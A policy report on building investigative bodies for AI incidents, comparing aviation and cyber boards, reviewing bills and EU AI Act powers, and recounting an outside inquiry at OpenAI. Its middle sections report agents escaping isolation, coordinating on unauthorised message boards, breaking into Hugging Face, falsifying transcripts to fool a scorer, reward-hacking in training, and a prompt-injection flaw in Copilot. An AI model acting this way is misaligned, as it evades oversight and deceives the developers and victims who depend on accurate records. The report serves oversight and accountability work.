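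The history of the US Chemical Safety Board shows that a company can delay complying with a subpoena for years by fighting it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010 and killed 11 workers, the rig's owner, Transocean, refused to comply fully with the board's subpoenas and argued that the board had no jurisdiction over the accident. An appeals court ruled for the board in 2014. The board has also struggled to fill its five seats, and for more than a year from 2020 it had only one member. In 2025 the White House proposed closing the board by the end of September 2026, but Congress continued to fund it for that year.

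The Cyber Safety Review Board had a weaker legal position but produced one remarkable report. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set it up in February 2022, under a presidential order, to review major cyber incidents. It had 20 standing members from government and industry, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warner (2025). They served alongside other jobs and could not issue subpoenas.

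Wheeler (2024), a security specialist, criticised the board's early choices of subject, telling a Senate committee that it seemed to pick uncontroversial topics "everyone already understands the fixes for". Its third report, published in April 2024, was much bolder, examining how hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft signing key in 2023 to read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. It also found that Microsoft had published a theory of how the key was stolen, realised that it lacked evidence for the theory, and left the statement uncorrected for months while the board kept asking about it.

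Microsoft cooperated without a subpoena, but it had strong reasons to. The federal government is one of its largest customers, and the State Department, which had discovered the intrusion, held its own evidence. An AI developer would have less reason to cooperate if only its own staff had seen the logs. Even with Microsoft's help, the board could not establish how the hackers had obtained the key.

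In 2023 the department sent Congress *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (DHS, 2023), which would have given the board a basis in law, but Congress did not pass it. Herr (2024) argued to the same Senate committee that only a body insulated "from market tumult and government turnover" could focus on the long term. A year later, on its first day in office, the new Trump administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the board's. The board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies, and never reported on it. In May 2025 four Democratic senators asked the department to bring the board back (ExecutiveGov, *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*). The bills introduced in Congress in late 2026 would create new boards instead.

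A basis in law would not have fully protected the cyber board. The NTSB has one, yet President Trump removed its vice chairman in May 2025, well before the vice chairman's term ended. But the NTSB kept its staff and open cases, while the cyber board lost everything in a day.

### Proposals for an AI board

The first proposals for AI were mostly about collecting reports. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) suggested a voluntary national hub where developers and whistleblowers could report dangerous capabilities and failures. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compared nine safety-critical industries to work out how to organise reporting. The Future Society, a non-profit, called for a national incident database, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). A framework written for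 the state of Utah went further. Companies testing AI products under relaxed rules would pledge to publish the findings of investigations into failures, according to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*

In the summer of 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, other developers disclosed their own containment failures. In August, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" (LawAI, 2026).

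Arnold and a colleague, Stephan Llerena, then called for a federal investigative agency in a Guardian article, which Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes at length. They observed that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined it did so with OpenAI's consent. Their agency would be able to compel documents and testimony, have staff who could examine AI systems, and bring in outside specialists such as METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. To protect developers, they proposed opening investigations only on clear triggers, limiting each one to its incident, legally protecting some confidential information and putting a single agency in charge.

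Senator Ed Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, introduced in September 2026, is the closest of the bills to this idea. The president would appoint the board's five members, subject to Senate confirmation, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. The trade site ExecutiveGov reports that the board would have subpoena power but no regulatory power, and would have to publish its findings and recommendations. It could investigate major incidents, near misses and failures of government oversight, and would run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses.

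Markey's board would mainly investigate cyber incidents in federal civilian systems and in private ones, particularly those that support critical infrastructure. It would suit a case in which an AI agent breaks into a power company, but would be poorly suited to one in which a model deceives its developer during training and never reaches anyone else's computers, although the second case may be a more important warning.

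Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced a rival bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, on 18 November. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that defends civilian networks. The board would have no enforcement power and its reviews would not assign liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that the board would need a majority vote to open an investigation and would have to publish its criteria for choosing cases.

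The NTSB's history is a reason not to put the board inside CISA. Congress created the NTSB inside the Department of Transportation in 1967, then made it independent through the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974. It can now criticise the government freely. In January 2026 Homendy said that inaction by government agencies had contributed to the collision a year earlier between an army helicopter and an airliner near Washington, which killed 67 people (Bloomberg Law, *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal 2025 Midair Crash Near Washington*, 2026). A board inside CISA would find it awkward to say the same about CISA. Such criticism may be needed, because in Australia's Medicare case the government itself failed to notice an AI agent.

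### Where the analogy strains

AI incidents are too numerous for a board the size of the NTSB to handle. Axios reported in September 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and outside researchers were examining "tens of thousands" of them, according to Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents*. The NTSB's aviation office issued 1,188 reports in the 2025 fiscal year with the equivalent of 118 full-time staff, or about ten reports per person. At this rate, 20,000 AI incidents a year would need 2,000 staff, nearly five times the NTSB's whole workforce.

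But just six of those 1,188 NTSB reports made recommendations. The other 1,182 only determined a probable cause. An AI board could make a similar distinction, with a short check for most incidents and a full investigation for a few. It would need a severity threshold to choose those few, and harm done is a poor measure on its own. The door plug accident killed nobody, but it revealed that a manufacturer had lost control of its repair process. For incidents involving AI agents, the board might also judge severity by whether the agent got around a safeguard, hid what it was doing or kept going after someone tried to stop it.

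The second difference is that a crash leaves wreckage, while an AI incident leaves data on the developer's own computers. Carnegie Mellon University (2026) adds, in slides for a government workshop on AI incidents, that it is difficult to work out the cause of a system's behaviour from what an observer can see. A metallurgist can tell from a broken bolt whether it failed slowly or suddenly, but nobody can yet read a model's weights with as much confidence. The difference is smaller in practice, though, because crash investigators can't always rely on wreckage either. In the door plug case, the bolts were missing and a photograph mattered more than the metal. Data also has one advantage over wreckage, because investigators can copy it and rerun parts of the event if the developer has kept the model and the environment it ran in.

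AI systems also exist in many copies, so a fault in one may be present in millions of conversations at once. Aircraft can share faults too, though these spread more slowly. When a FedEx Boeing 757 landed with its wheels up in 2023, one of its escape slides jammed, and a check of the company's 757s found the wrong kind of latch on about 24 percent of doors. The NTSB made recommendations covering other Boeing models with the same latch. A board's investigation of one case can therefore cover all the copies, which for AI would considerably reduce the number of separate inquiries.

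Speed is a more serious problem than numbers. Tatyana Bolton, a former CISA official quoted in the R Street Institute's *Can NTSB-style oversight work for cybersecurity?*, said that timelines alone would make a cyber version of the NTSB "almost impossible". The door plug report took 17 months, and a developer may replace a model several times in that period. The NTSB handles delays by making recommendations before it finishes an investigation. It called for limits on helicopter routes near Washington's airport six weeks after the 2025 collision, most of a year before the full report. An AI board would have to rely mainly on early recommendations like these, and its final report would serve more to correct the early findings than to prevent the next incident.

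The start and end of an AI incident are also hard to pin down, and attempts to define one in law have left gaps. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face attack. But the bill counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in such a test, a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* concludes that only one of the EU law's four kinds of serious incident, serious harm to property or the environment, could plausibly cover the Hugging Face case. A definition based on the boundary an agent crossed would avoid both gaps, because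 it would apply whether the agent started in a test or a product, and however much damage it did.

The party system may be the hardest part to copy. In aviation, the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union all know the aircraft well and have opposing interests. In many AI incidents, one company built the model, ran it and kept the logs, so no other party knows enough to contradict its engineers. The victim could take part, as Services Australia might have done in the Medicare case, but it would know only its own side of the intrusion. An AI board would therefore need more technical staff of its own, or independent specialists to fill the role of the unions and airlines.

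Aviation's experience seems most useful for near misses, since there will be many of them before a disaster. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, many companies already gather user complaints and bug reports that serve some of the same purpose. The difficulty with Markey's reporting system is anonymity. Hundreds of thousands of pilots fly in the United States, so a report without a name reveals little about who wrote it, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a description detailed enough to be useful would often reveal which one it came from. A near-miss system for frontier AI would have to rely more on a legal promise not to punish whoever reports than on hiding the source.

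## The evidence an AI investigation needs: the Hugging Face case

An AI investigator depends on records that the developer holds, and has to know what each kind can prove in order to ask for the right ones. Two papers offer checklists of such records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from the possible causes of an incident and identifies the records that would reveal them. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) starts from what the investigator can reach. In the summer of 2026, three outsiders went into OpenAI to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and their inquiry shows how many of these records an investigator can get in practice.

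### What each kind of evidence can show

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors are faults in how the developer trained or built the system. Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as an unclear request or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are mistakes the agent makes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. Eight kinds of evidence are relevant to these causes.

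| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Which system acted, and whether a later test uses the same one | Why it acted that way |
| Prompts | What the developer and user asked for and ruled out | Whether the agent understood |
| Transcripts with written reasoning | What the agent did, in order, and often its apparent reason | Whether the written reason is the real one |
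| Tool records | What the agent's tools did and returned, and what it had permission to use | Anything the agent did outside those tools |
| Change logs | What the developer altered before the behaviour appeared | Which of several changes caused it |
| Training data and methods | Whether training rewarded the behaviour | How much that contributed to this incident |
| Staff interviews | Who knew what, and why they decided as they did | Whatever staff forget or prefer not to mention |
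| Ability to rerun the model | Whether the behaviour recurs, and what makes it stop | Exactly what happened the first time |

Transcripts are the most useful of these because they bear on all three groups of causes. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Nobody outside Microsoft could tell from the public notices whether Copilot had misidentified the hidden text as a request from its user, or had correctly identified it as outside text and followed it anyway. The two failures need different repairs, and the written reasoning might have shown which one occurred.

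Written reasoning can also mislead, because it does not always match the process that led to an action. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalising models for writing about cheating led them to hide it. Investigators therefore have to check what an agent wrote against what it did.

Change logs were of limited help when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering in April 2025. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to cause the problem. In such a case, investigators can use a log to list the possible causes, but to identify the actual cause they would have to test versions of the model with and without each change.

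### Three levels of access

An investigator with black-box access sees only a system's inputs and outputs, which is enough to establish whether the system tends to behave in a certain way. Grey-box access adds records of the system in use, including prompts, logs, tool records and any documents it consulted, so the investigator can reconstruct what happened in a particular case. White-box access adds the weights, the training data and the records of how the developer produced the model, so the investigator can look for the origin of the behaviour.

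Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. A regulator with black-box access can show that the assistant does this systematically, but can't tell whether the fault lies in the model or in the material it receives. The firm, with grey-box access, can replay requests and find that the suspicious document the assistant consulted does not produce the behaviour by itself. Only the model's developer can search the training data and find the corrupted examples. Even this does not quite prove the cause, because the methods for tracing behaviour to training data are approximate in large models.

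An investigator can rerun the model to test suspected causes, for example by removing one and seeing whether the behaviour stops. But models can respond differently to identical input, and the developer may have updated or withdrawn the model since the incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record that ties a behaviour to the exact model, settings and data behind it. Without such a record, outsiders have to take the developer's word that they are testing the right model. Their scheme is untested, and they call it a first scaffold.

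### Evidence that disappears

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also rank evidence by how quickly it disappears, so that investigators can collect the most fragile first. Data in the working memory of the chips that run a model may last less than one request. The full text the model receives at each step is usually lost unless somebody logs it. Logs and an agent's stored notes last longer but may expire or change. Weights and training data are the most durable. The durable evidence is usually the hardest for a victim to reach because the developer holds it.

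Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation begins. They report that Anthropic keeps inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detects a violation of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers opt out of storage. Thirty days may be too short, because OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice the Medicare intrusion. If a similar incident in a customer's account took as long to notice, a developer with a 30-day limit would already have deleted the transcript.

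Investigators must also be able to show that nobody has altered the evidence. For unchanging files such as weights, they can compute a hash, a short code that changes if the file does, and keep a list of everyone who handles the file, called the chain of custody. A database that changes daily needs a dated copy. It is harder to show that a log is unaltered if the agents under investigation could access it, a problem that OpenAI faced.

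### The inquiry at OpenAI

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, agents that it had meant to isolate from each other began communicating, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and made this public the next day.

METR responded by urging AI companies to track such incidents systematically and examine the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

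OpenAI agreed to an outside inquiry on 29 July, though a narrower one. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises in three visits, and published their results on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list the seven questions they agreed with OpenAI:

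1. Which models took part, and had OpenAI intended them for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked to include the last question. The first six resemble questions in METR's proposal. The agreement left out three other topics from the proposal: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

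OpenAI set the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the evidence came from 7 July or later. The agents' further intrusions into OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July, fell outside that period.

The investigators had good access to transcripts. They received about 1,300, all with the agents' raw written reasoning, and a copy of the agents' main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files from the period. They also learned what instructions the agents started with, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who explained, among other things, how staff had assembled the records.

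The investigators had much less evidence about the origins of the agents' behavior. They did not examine the training data, and OpenAI redacted some of what they wrote about how it had trained and used the main model. They had excellent grey-box records, but they could not prompt this model, which even black-box investigators can usually do. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers had no access either. Locking up a dangerous model is sensible and preserves it for later investigation, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the agents would have behaved differently with, say, solvable tasks.

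OpenAI did not pay the investigators, in line with METR's policy, but it gave them free access to its models for analysis, which they valued at about $400,000. An investigator who refused free access would need a budget of similar size for one incident.

### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents communicated on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on a model that was already public, GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off for the test.

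Because of a mistake in the test, many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They looked for ways to cheat and came across each other. According to Wijk and colleagues, the main reason for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The investigators had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully.

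The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely stopped them. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

Agents deliberately inserted false records into at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent. They did this to fool the scorer, which they expected to read the transcripts and look for cheating. OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The investigators found little sign that agents were trying to deceive humans, although the false records could still mislead a reader.

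### Estimating what was missing

At first, OpenAI chose which transcripts the investigators would see. Its staff searched for signs of the intrusion and handed over about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. On 3 August the investigators proposed collecting a wider set of data so they could check whether they had seen all the relevant activity. They also offered to go ahead without it if their report described the gaps, and OpenAI chose this option because assembling the data would have taken much longer.

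During their second visit, the investigators tested the collection by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI looked again and traced six. It then checked about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25 percent. Allowing for missed matches, OpenAI estimated that the collection contained roughly 30 percent of the activity. It invited the investigators back for a third visit and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it had used a simple search for any agent that had accessed the message board.

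The larger collection changed the report. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified some records. They also learned that they had mistaken the name of an agent, one of the most important organisers on the board, for a phase of the agents' project. If they had published after the second visit, the report would have contained that mistake and missed one of its main findings.

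They then repeated the test on the final collection, using 100 new messages from 7 to 13 July, excluding file transfers. An AI system traced 93 of the messages to the exact actions that produced them. For another six, it found only the agent that had probably written the message or set up a program to send it. It could not trace the last one. Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents in their collection were responsible for "well over 95%" of activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured slightly over 90% of it.

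A little arithmetic shows how far 100 messages can support these figures. Suppose that agents missing from the collection wrote a share *p* of all messages. The chance that a random sample of 100 includes no more than one of their messages is

(1 − *p*)^100 + 100*p*(1 − *p*)^99.

If *p* is 5.4 percent, this chance is about 2.5 percent, so the observed result would be quite unlikely if *p* were any larger. *p* could also be close to zero. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of the collection written by agents is therefore about 94.6 percent to almost 100 percent. The best estimate is 99 percent, but the sample alone does not quite rule out a share below 95 percent. For the share of messages traced to an exact action, which was 93 messages in the sample, the interval is about 86 to 97 percent.

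The board held about 63,000 messages, not counting files. If missing agents wrote 1 percent of them, that would be about 630 messages; if they wrote 5.4 percent, about 3,400. A larger sample would narrow this range. If the true share was 1 percent, a sample of 300 messages would have less than a 5 percent chance of containing none of theirs, so tracing all 300 would be good evidence that the share was below 1 percent.

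Even a perfect result would be weak evidence about rare events. If one message in a thousand, 63 in all, discussed a plan to deceive OpenAI's staff, a random sample of 100 would have only about a one in ten chance of including any of them. The sample also came from a single message board, and agents sometimes communicated elsewhere. The investigators' scans suggested that these other channels carried a small minority of the traffic, but the sample could not confirm this. An agent that read the board without posting could not appear in the sample, however much it did at Hugging Face.

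The confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that each match is correct, yet the two searches for the same 15 messages found three and six of them. When search errors are this large, improving the search can matter more than enlarging the sample.

### False and incomplete records

The false records the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. Their automatic search had missed some known examples, so they expected the true share to be somewhat above 7 percent. They looked for more elaborate falsification and found none, but could not rule it out, because a successful forgery might leave no trace in the transcript.

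OpenAI described the same behaviour in its own technical report, but wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. Wijk and colleagues, however, had found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements can be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use other logs. In that case, an investigator should also ask for those logs and compare them with the transcripts.

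There was a similar doubt about the message board. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a week after the period in scope. By 19 July, agents had enough control over the servers that they could have altered or deleted messages. The investigators had seen agents try and fail to delete messages before then, and thought it unlikely that anyone had materially changed the board, but they had no transcripts from 19 July to check this against.

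Other gaps had ordinary causes. Some transcripts ended early, and restarts of the agents' computing environments had wiped parts of others. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators estimated them from the points where the time happened to appear in an agent's transcript. To test this method, they hid known times and estimated each one from the others. The median error was 12 seconds, and the largest was about nine hours.

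An earlier message board disappeared when OpenAI moved to a new server on 6 July. OpenAI had preserved the old server's storage, so some of the board's messages may still exist, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the move. For the rest, they relied on OpenAI's assurance that they weren't missing any critical steps.

Hugging Face's own records offered a check that neither the agents nor OpenAI controlled. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. A standing body could routinely compare records in this way if it had the power to collect logs from victims as well as developers.

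### A suspect as analyst

The three investigators could not have read the transcripts in six days, because many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It searched the transcripts, labelled behaviour, traced the sampled messages and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read selected passages and checked what they could.

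The model made mistakes that Wijk and colleagues did not catch for some time. It left a large amount of data out of a chart for an early draft. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive. Wijk and colleagues thought a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of its errors.

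The model may also have lied, which would be more troubling. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had just cooperated with other agents in activity they knew to be unwanted, and the model was then used to analyze the records of that cooperation. The investigators noticed no lies, but were not confident they would have caught any. The risk is smaller for quoted messages, which a person can look up, than for the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, which rests largely on the model reporting few examples.

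One remedy would be to have another company's model repeat the analysis, and to have people check a random sample of the passages that both models classified as harmless. The developer might refuse to let a competitor's model read its transcripts unless the model ran on an isolated computer. A standing body could settle the terms of access before an incident.

### Who controlled the report

Under the agreement, Wijk and colleagues could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. The two sides tried to agree on wording to describe each removal, and the report would open with a statement on whether OpenAI had removed anything important without such a description. According to the published statement, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from what the text mentions.

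The removals still limit what readers can check. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details about the main model and about how often the agents' environments restarted. It commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some of their drafting decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

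Critics thought OpenAI had too much control over the terms of the investigation. In comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the investigators had no access to the model behind 95 percent of the activity, and called it unacceptable to rely on an implicated model if models might be scheming together. A commenter compared the inquiry to the earlier investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which the commenter considered closer to a cover-up. Another comment pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return when their first access proved insufficient.

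Wijk and colleagues were much more favourable. They thought it very valuable for outsiders to arrive while a company is still investigating, and called the exercise "an excellent precedent". The repeated visits support their view. A company intent on a cover-up would be very unlikely to confirm that its first set of transcripts was seriously incomplete and then supply four times as many. The inquiry was conducted better than its terms required, but the critics are right about the terms. OpenAI could have refused to cooperate at any point, and the next company may do so.

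### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, covers much of what the agreement had kept from the outsiders, including training. OpenAI reviewed past training runs and found that cheating had increased during the runs that contributed to the incident. In one case, an agent obtained a hidden answer and copied it, and training rewarded it for doing so. During one of the training runs, unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as frequent overall, but the more serious forms became much more common.

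The report also describes warnings that OpenAI missed. Around 26 May an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June staff responding to an alert from a security tool traced the activity to agents in a hacking test, which were again using an improvised message board. The staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal server. It made repairs and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, the day before the agents set up the board they used for the attack.

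OpenAI said the leaders responsible for incident response had not been aware of the board or its significance at that point. The staff who handled the June alert did know about it, and investigators could use interviews and internal messages to examine why the information went no further. The outside inquiry could not examine this, even though the June alert fell within the dates it covered, because its scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's response.

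Some of OpenAI's claims about safeguards would also benefit from an outside check. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it added the instructions and controls from its public products. It is not clear which model it tested. OpenAI also said that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. An outsider could test this by running the monitor on the preserved transcripts, along with ordinary ones to measure how often it raises false alarms.

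The two reports differ on some facts. Wijk and colleagues wrote that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI counted 14. OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the test, whereas the outsiders thought most agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better would help against agents seeking answers, but would do little about agents that attack whatever they take to be grading them.

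OpenAI called the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of events. The outsiders could not assess this claim because the agreement excluded the question of whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. But several OpenAI researchers told them that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. Together with the 44 incidents in METR's collection, this suggests that the contributing events were less rare than OpenAI implied, even if an attack on this scale was unusual.

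OpenAI had hired outside help, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, while OpenAI had read their drafts and drew on their work. Agreement between the two reports should therefore not count as two independent confirmations.

### Demands from officials

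State attorneys general and members of Congress also demanded records from OpenAI. An attorney general can often compel a company to produce documents during an investigation, and a congressional committee can issue a subpoena, but an individual member of Congress can only ask. Officials with these legal powers could pursue the questions that OpenAI excluded from the outside inquiry, starting with the missed alerts. Senator Markey's proposed federal board would have such powers too.

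Like the three investigators, a committee that received 1,300 transcripts would have to analyse them, but probably with less technical help and no free computing. It could also receive an incomplete set without realising it, as the investigators did at first. Officials should ask how OpenAI selected the records, and request a full list of the test runs from the period and a copy of the message board. Their own experts could then draw a random sample from these and check whether the committee had received the matching transcripts.

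## Inspection and audit rights over AI developers in law

The three outsiders who investigated OpenAI saw what the company agreed to show them. Governments can write a right of access into law instead, and several have begun to. Four legal powers matter for fact-finding, and a law can grant any of them without the others:

- With a power to receive incident reports, an authority learns that something has gone wrong, but only if the developer has noticed it and decided that it counts.
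- With a power to demand documents, the authority can ask its own questions and obtain logs, policies and internal messages. It still relies on the developer to search its records properly.
- With a power to test a model, investigators can find out how it tends to behave, though not what it did on a particular night.
- With a power to enter premises or systems, investigators can look for evidence that the developer did not select for them.

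| Regime | Incident reports | Documents | Testing | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Yes | Yes, with fines for refusal | Yes | Systems, but not premises |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, usually within 15 days | Only through ordinary legal investigations | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes, within 72 hours | Mostly through ordinary legal investigations | No | No |
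| FRONTIER Act, a US federal bill | Yes, within 72 hours | Outside assessors' reports and the material behind them | Only through outside assessors | Only through outside assessors |
| UK AI Security Institute | No legal duty | No | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees |
| Paris Call, a voluntary declaration | A promise to share alerts | No | A promise, "where appropriate" | No |

### The EU AI Act

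The AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, the widest powers in the table. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The Act places the heaviest duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk.

A panel of independent scientists can prompt an inquiry by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert". Under *Article 90*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the panel may do this if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. It also needs the support of a majority of the panel's members, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so abstaining has the same effect as voting against it. The Commission may decline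 to act on an alert, and it can open an inquiry without one.

Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain to the Commission that the model's provider has broken the rules (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). A company that is only a victim cannot use this channel, so Hugging Face could not have complained through it just because OpenAI's agents had attacked it.

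The Commission usually starts by requesting documents under Article 91. It can ask for the technical documentation that developers must already keep, and any further information it needs to assess their compliance. In each request, it must state the purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the whole system, since the AI Office can't judge compliance without reliable information about the models.

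Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and the Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code.

The article does not specify how deep this access goes. The Commission settled that in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) on 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Access may include the model's weights, its hosting infrastructure, and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". Evaluators may also inspect and change the system's state while interacting with it. The Commission can make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, so that the company cannot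 learn what they are testing for.

The regulation also requires the Commission, when choosing experts, to consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, along with shared ownership, management or staff. The developer may object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission can keep a standing list of experts and appoint from it without a new selection procedure, so it could begin an evaluation much faster than the ad hoc Hague commissions did.

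With its powers over documents and models combined, the Commission could obtain seven of the eight kinds of evidence that an AI investigation needs, from transcripts to the ability to rerun the model. The eighth is staff interviews, and neither article lets the Commission question employees, although it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before making a formal request. An investigator who wanted to know why OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue after the June alert would have to work from written records.

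The articles do not mention entering premises either. EU legislators clearly knew how to grant this power, because the earlier Digital Services Act lets the Commission inspect the premises of very large online platforms. Remote access to systems may often be a good substitute, since most of the evidence is digital. It is less useful if the Commission suspects that a company has hidden a system's existence, because an access request must specify what the Commission wants to see.

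### Fines and orders

Under Article 101, a developer that refuses information or access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission can also ask a provider under Article 93 to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it finds on first examination that the provider has broken the Act.

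These powers make the Commission a strong investigator, but it differs from fact-finding bodies such as the Dogger Bank commission or the NTSB because it also decides whether the facts amount to a violation and sets the penalty. A company that answers its questions may therefore be helping to build a case against itself, and will probably have lawyers check every answer. None of these articles requires the Commission to publish an account of what happened. The implementing regulation also has detailed rules for protecting business secrets in the file, so the public could learn much less from a Commission case than from an NTSB report.

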